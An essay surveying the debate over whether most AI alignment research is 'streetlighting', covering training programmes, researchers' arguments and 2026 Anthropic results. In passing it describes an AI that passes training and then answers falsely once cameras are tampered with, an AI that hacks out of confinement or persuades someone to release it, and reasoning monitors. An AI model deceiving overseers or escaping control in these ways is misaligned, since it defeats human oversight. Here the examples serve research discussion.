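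A commenter called aysja thought that researchers in a field without settled methods need different skills. They have to invent concepts, connect details to the larger picture, and above all tolerate being confused for a long time. Einstein, aysja noted, took about ten years to develop one of his main ideas. Another reader wanted to believe this but had not yet seen convincing work from anyone who had these qualities and wasn't also visibly very clever. A third pointed out that funders cannot easily tell a researcher who will eventually make a discovery like Einstein's from one who is merely confused.

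### Who actually enters the field

Wentworth blamed the shortage of suitable people mainly on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He believed these clubs had been the main route into alignment and attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. Kidd replied that this seemed quite wrong, at least for MATS. Only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest round, most applicants had come through personal recommendations, followed by posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and, last among the main sources, AI safety student groups.

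These figures count against Wentworth's account of recruitment, but less against his claim about skills. Someone can have a job or a master's degree and still know far less mathematics than a physics postdoc. Applicants may also have first heard of alignment at a student club and then applied years later after a friend recommended MATS.

Competition for places has since grown. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). The share of applicants with doctoral-level education had risen from 20% to 28% over the four previous cohorts, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The figure for summer 2026 is 8%, but the education levels listed for that cohort add up to 75%, so it is probably not comparable with the earlier figures.

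The scoring formula gives a better idea of what the programme looks for. For the empirical track, MATS gave technical execution 35% of the total score, and mathematics 20% of that:

0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07

Mathematics therefore counted directly for 7% of the score, compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering. This fits Wentworth's complaint, but MATS also has a theory track, and the interpretability teams that chose among the applicants gave mathematics much more weight.

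MATS also found that a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors later rated them. Only admitted applicants have ratings, which weakens any correlation between test scores and ratings, but the same result appeared in three cohorts. The analysis recommends that reviewers keep looking at applicants' publications, one of their most consistent signals. That would favour Bob over Alice, and mentors' ratings cannot show whether this is a mistake, because they measure how well someone did in the programme, not whether their research addressed a bottleneck.

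### Changing incentives or building a separate community

Kwa argued that harmful streetlighting comes mostly from bad incentives, not from a lack of skill, and that the field should therefore change the incentives instead of just recruiting cleverer people. The earlier calculation partly supports him, since the split depended heavily on how long people stayed. Wentworth could answer that his recruits would stay longer because they would make progress. That is plausible, but a physicist who needs three years to produce anything will still struggle to live on six-month grants.

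Kidd agreed that newcomers should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some to have unconditional funding for one to two years. Another commenter suggested forecasting how much MIRI would like a piece of research five years later, so that funders who trust MIRI could support work whose value is not yet obvious. This would reward research that MIRI likes, which helps only if MIRI judges well. MATS now offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 75% of participants continue into it. The extension gives them more time than Alice had, but they must first complete a 12-week project.

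Wentworth also wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that their colleagues reward progress on hard problems. A physics doctoral student in the comments described the dilemma this is meant to solve. The student wanted to help but saw no obvious way in except MATS, and feared they would end up doing streetlight research there. Some replied that even a useless project would let the student learn about the field and argue with people in it. TsviBT disagreed, saying it would use up the student's energy and hope and pressure them to do the same kind of work afterwards. Kidd defended the value of good mentors and of peers who look for flaws in new ideas.

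Separation also has a drawback. One critic noted that theorists already lack reliable signs that their mathematics will be useful, and a community cut off from experimental researchers would hear fewer objections. That could protect a promising idea, but it could also help people persist with a bad one for years.

### Programmes that try the remedy

Iliad, the organisation behind the ILIAD conference, now runs something close to Wentworth's proposal. It chooses applicants for its autumn courses and fellowship on "estimated mathematical strength", according to its *Announcing* (2026). Iliad looks mainly for people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and its four-week introductory course took 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026. The entry standard was still far below the level of a physics postdoc. An organiser told someone who had taken undergraduate calculus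 and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that they would probably have got in. The course also overlaps with the rest of the field, with days on debate and mechanistic interpretability as well as agent foundations.

The organisation has since added three fellowships starting between October and December. Iliad (2026) attributes the expansion to the number and quality of its applicants and to a belief that little time remains. So some people with mathematical training want to do this work. But each fellowship lasts only 11 to 14 weeks, about as long as Alice spent on ELK.

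The organisers of AFFINE, a 2026 theory seminar, tried to change incentives by telling 30 participants that nobody would judge them on output. *AFFINE a retrospective* reports that the participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting to say that people were focusing far too much on visible results. They asked for ambitious theory and told people to avoid problems on which anyone could make significant progress in a month. Participants then spent more time at whiteboards. The organisers believe the participants eventually began to think more freely.

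This suggests that people can keep the habits of a competitive field even where those habits aren't rewarded, and that plain instructions may help. It is less clear that anyone was flinching from hard problems, since participants seem to have been seeking approval more than avoiding difficulty. A month later, they rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem 8.6 out of 10. The organisers chose not to measure research output, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone made progress on a hard problem.

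## Whether most alignment research is in fact irrelevant

### A test of relevance

In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth proposed a test for whether research is progress on the hard problem. He asks whether it will still matter once somebody has solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed in ways nobody can yet predict.

Researchers might train a monitor to spot deception in the reasoning that today's models write out in words. If the eventual solution involves AIs that do not reason in words, developers will have to discard the monitor, however well it worked. A theorem about which concepts any mind would find useful would still apply to those AIs. But the theorem might turn out to be unnecessary, so remaining applicable is not enough to make research valuable.

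Nate Soares asks a similar question in "How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge" (2022), one of the posts Wentworth offers in place of a full argument. Soares expects that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does, and asks what each plan would do about that. One plan he considers is to build AIs that tell the truth. Developers can train an AI to be truthful about things they can check, but Soares's test also requires a reason to expect it to stay truthful after it gains abilities that nobody trained it for.

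Researchers often tell Wentworth that their work could be a useful part of a larger solution. He thinks this claim is harder to support than they realise, because a part has to fit the other parts, and nobody yet knows what those are.

The test also requires people to guess what a solution will look like. Wentworth thinks that in many cases anyone can see fairly clearly that the work does not lead to one. He was replying to Leo Gao, who had described a case where experts were sure of a similar judgement and were wrong.

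### Gao's comparison with language models

Gao agreed that most prosaic alignment work is basically streetlighting, but not that the whole field has gone astray. For years, some researchers in language and computer vision said that neural networks were only matching surface patterns, with no grasp of meaning and no model of the world, so making them larger was not progress towards intelligence. Many held this view well into the GPT era. Gao thinks even the sceptics now have to admit that neural networks were substantial progress, whether or not something more is needed.

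The example shows that work experts see as a detour can still lead to the goal. It doesn't show which alignment research is like that, and many other detours in the history of AI didn't lead there. Wentworth accepted that progress need not look like a direct attack on the hard problem, but he objected that in alignment the poor ideas are the ones that spread.

Gao then suggested interpretability as prosaic work that might last. Gao said that when GPT-2 was writing made-up articles about unicorns, nobody knew whether this was a first step towards general intelligence or an amusement people would soon forget, and that interpretability could now be in the same position.

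Wentworth largely agreed. He does not usually count interpretability as prosaic alignment, and said its culture is much closer to that of a field without streetlighting. He still thought 90% of the work was poor, usually because of streetlighting, but the pressures that determine which ideas spread did not seem too bad to him. He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as much time as they seemed to have.

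This is a large concession, because interpretability is one of the field's best-known areas. It also changes the objection. Wentworth still accuses most interpretability researchers of streetlighting, but he worries that the area as a whole will run out of time. TsviBT, who otherwise defended him, went further and said that the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by streetlighting, but would take a very long time.

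Gao listed four other directions as plausibly good. Wentworth called them basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. He made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of a network's error landscape affects what it learns. He gave no reasons there, so readers cannot tell whether the four directions fail his test or he simply expects little from them.

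### Tractability and uncertainty about the bottleneck

Kwa, who had warned against persisting with doomed agendas, argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sound preference for problems people can make progress on. Kwa added that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are.

The disagreement matters because a small improvement on a bottleneck can help more than a large improvement elsewhere. Suppose alignment succeeds only if people solve both a bottleneck problem, with a 1% chance, and everything else, with a 50% chance. The chance of success is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. Raising the 50% to 90% through work on the easier problems adds 0.4 percentage points, while raising the 1% to 2% through work on the bottleneck adds 0.5.

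Now suppose there is only a 30% chance that the theorists have identified the real bottleneck, and that their work doesn't help with it if they are wrong. The expected gain falls to 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 points, and the easier work is better. The numbers are invented, but theorists do name different bottlenecks. Wentworth puts natural abstraction first, Soares worries about how abilities and good behaviour generalise, and TsviBT emphasises that nobody understands how values are held in a mind. These problems may overlap, in which case the disagreement would matter less.

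Ryan Kidd of MATS called Wentworth's verdicts on ELK and debate massively overconfident and said experiments on both had made progress that worst-case theory did not predict.

In worst-case reasoning, a critic takes a proposed way to train an AI and looks for any possible AI that would defeat it. In the diamond example, an AI trained to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. It would score as well as an honest AI in training, then give false answers whenever somebody tampered with the cameras. The critic has shown that the method can fail, but not how often a real network would learn the wrong rule.

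Kidd said he would give up on ELK and debate if theory proved that even a patchwork of imperfect methods couldn't work, but that no such proof exists. He suspects that people often declare trial and error hopeless at the first apparent hurdle. Experiments can show that they gave up too soon. But experimenters can measure honesty only where they know the right answer, so a good result with today's models doesn't show whether the method would work where nobody can check. Wentworth and Kidd disagree mainly about how much evidence the checkable cases provide about the uncheckable ones.

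### Theory and contact with real systems

Nate Showell reversed Wentworth's charge, arguing that the ungrounded work is theory that has no contact with real systems. Adam Shai, in a comment shared by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, said that people can easily fall for philosophically beautiful ideas, and that the test of such ideas is what people can do with them. Shai disagrees with much of the mainstream approach but credits it with finding structure in real networks and demonstrating worrying behaviour.

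Oldenziel, who helped organise the ILIAD conference, rejected Wentworth's blanket dismissal of mainstream research. Oldenziel considers debate and other research on delegated oversight vitally important. Demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour may not be deep science, but they have probably influenced policy more than long essays on theory. Oldenziel also thinks mathematical research is neglected and possibly crucial. But it may come too late, and if it succeeds, it will have to engage with ordinary experimental work.

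TsviBT answered that experiments can examine real systems at the wrong level. Someone who wants to understand arithmetic should not study a calculator's transistors, even though the transistors determine every answer. Similarly, a complete record of a network's activity might reveal little about its goals.

Another participant replied with the example of heredity. Biologists had to find genes to explain why children resemble their parents, because a theory of noses and eyebrows would not have explained it. TsviBT agreed that this discovery was important, but said that alignment needs something closer to the study of organs and how they develop, focused on structures in a mind that people can understand and design. The other participant worried that an AI with a better grasp of the lower level could exploit it without anyone noticing. TsviBT thought that such an AI would find something to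 exploit anyway, so people should learn how to build one that does not want to.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical side of alignment, partly agreed with Wentworth. She considers the broad goals of agent foundations necessary to any serious approach, but gives another reason why so few people pursue them. MIRI had promoted the agenda, and when it essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. Kosoy also criticised MIRI for being poorly organised and something of an echo chamber, and for engaging too little with earlier research. If she is right, researchers left these problems partly because of what happened at MIRI, not only because the problems are hard.

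A reply to Oldenziel distinguished where one more researcher would do the most good from what the field would have to look like for people to feel good about the future, two questions the argument tends to conflate. It argued that prosaic research is valuable but much less neglected, so another theorist would add more than another prosaic researcher. This is a reason to move people towards theory, but it doesn't imply that the rest of the field is worthless.

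### Wentworth's own programme since the post

Wentworth's research passes his test if natural abstractions are what he thinks they are. *The Plan* explains why with the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time an observer can predict the gas only from a few quantities that the collisions leave unchanged, such as its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. A superintelligence would be limited to the same quantities, because the limit comes from the gas, not the observer's mind.

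Wentworth's general plan had changed little by the end of 2025, and the theory of natural latents still had large gaps. It might identify the variables that belong in a gas law, for example, but it reveals little about the law that relates them, or about the form in which a network stores its concepts. Wentworth hopes to make progress by training different networks on real-world data and looking for regularities in how they represent it, which would connect the theory to real systems.

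He thinks singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary tool for this. A commenter objected that its basic version describes an idealised learner that compares every possible setting of a network, while real training moves through the settings in small steps. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. By the commenter's rough estimate, training would need on the order of e^(1000c) steps to find it, for some constant c. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, that falls to around e^(50c). What a network learns therefore depends heavily on the path training can take, which the basic theory leaves out. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously.

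Others doubted the last steps of Wentworth's plan, in which people find a suitable goal among an AI's concepts and direct the AI's planning towards that goal. One thought that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not have them in a usable form. Another asked how anyone would edit a person to spend decades on one mathematical problem, since the person's values are spread across habits, drives and principles and would soon return. Somebody replied that people can plan for goals they do not hold almost as well as for their own, so the ability to plan may be separable from the goal, at least for a short time.

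These objections resemble Wentworth's own complaint about research meant to be part of a larger solution. Natural latents will help align a superintelligence only if its concepts match human ones closely enough and its planning can be redirected. His theorem can be correct and general even if neither is true.

### How much of the field the charge covers

Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers he knows do work that looks good for addressing the big problem. He named Redwood, METR and ARC as organisations he is close to, and said that academia or MATS might be very different. He argued that these researchers are intelligent and care about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work could not help even if it succeeded. In his view, Wentworth should be able to convince them that their agendas are doomed if he is right, and Stein-Perlman was sure that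 Wentworth could not.

TsviBT replied that people protect certain assumptions, and that a single protected assumption can hide flaws in several plans. For example, someone attached to the idea of confining a powerful AI may hear that it could hack its way out or talk somebody into releasing it, and decide that no AI will become that capable. They will then also see nothing wrong with a plan to release AIs gradually and recall any that misbehave. This could explain why Wentworth fails to persuade people, but so could weaknesses in his arguments.

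Another commenter had met 100 to 200 people working on AI safety in about two years, and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work whose results are easy to show. This does not necessarily contradict Stein-Perlman, because he was asking whether the work of people close to established organisations looked useful, while the commenter was asking whether a wider group was facing the hardest problems. Neither sample is representative of the field.

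Readers were still divided a year later, when LessWrong's users reviewed the posts of 2024. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 363 people voted. Kwa gave Wentworth's post −4, objecting that the posts it links to don't sufficiently explain its verdict on the field, and that the field, including many approaches in agent foundations, was growing every year. The announcement of the results highlighted Kwa's review as particularly interesting. Another reviewer dismissed Wentworth's post as psychologising about opponents.

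A third reviewer gave Wentworth's post +4 for its accounts of streetlighting and flinching, but did not give it the top score of +9 because of how Wentworth defines the field. The reviewer thinks that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming at a particular problem. On this view, the relevance test is misleading even when people apply it correctly, because scientists often cannot say in advance what their understanding will be good for.

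Research that fails the test may also do harm. *What just happened?* argues that "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. If so, some of this research was highly relevant to how quickly powerful AI arrived. That would be a further objection to it, separate from streetlighting, and researchers could not answer it by showing that their techniques work.

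### Two results from 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) tested how far alignment training carries over to new situations. It used older Claude models and a test of fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

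The training on similar cases is a good example of what worries Wentworth. It improved the measure the researchers were tracking and little else, so a team that looked only at that measure would have thought it was succeeding. But Kutasov and colleagues looked further and found training that generalised better. That favours Kidd's view that researchers should keep experimenting after the first failure. It is also some evidence against expecting good behaviour to be shallow, but people could judge the models' behaviour in all of these cases, and Soares's worry is about an AI too capable for people to check in this way.

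On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey also announced that the interpretability team would shift from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools to build monitors for its models in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

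Wentworth's supporters can read this as the drift he described, in which a team finds an ambitious problem hard and moves to one with quicker results. It happened in an area he had judged less harshly than most. The decision also fits his doubt that interpretability would finish in time. Kwa's argument supports the opposite reading, that the team tried a difficult approach, saw that progress was slow and stopped before it became another doomed agenda.

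Which reading is better depends partly on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it is only a few years away, a full explanation of neural networks that takes decades will come too late, and imperfect monitors may be more useful because they might help people catch failures in the AIs that come first. To pass Wentworth's test, though, the translations would have to remain accurate for AIs that think in ways today's models do not, and people would need some way to tell when they no longer were.
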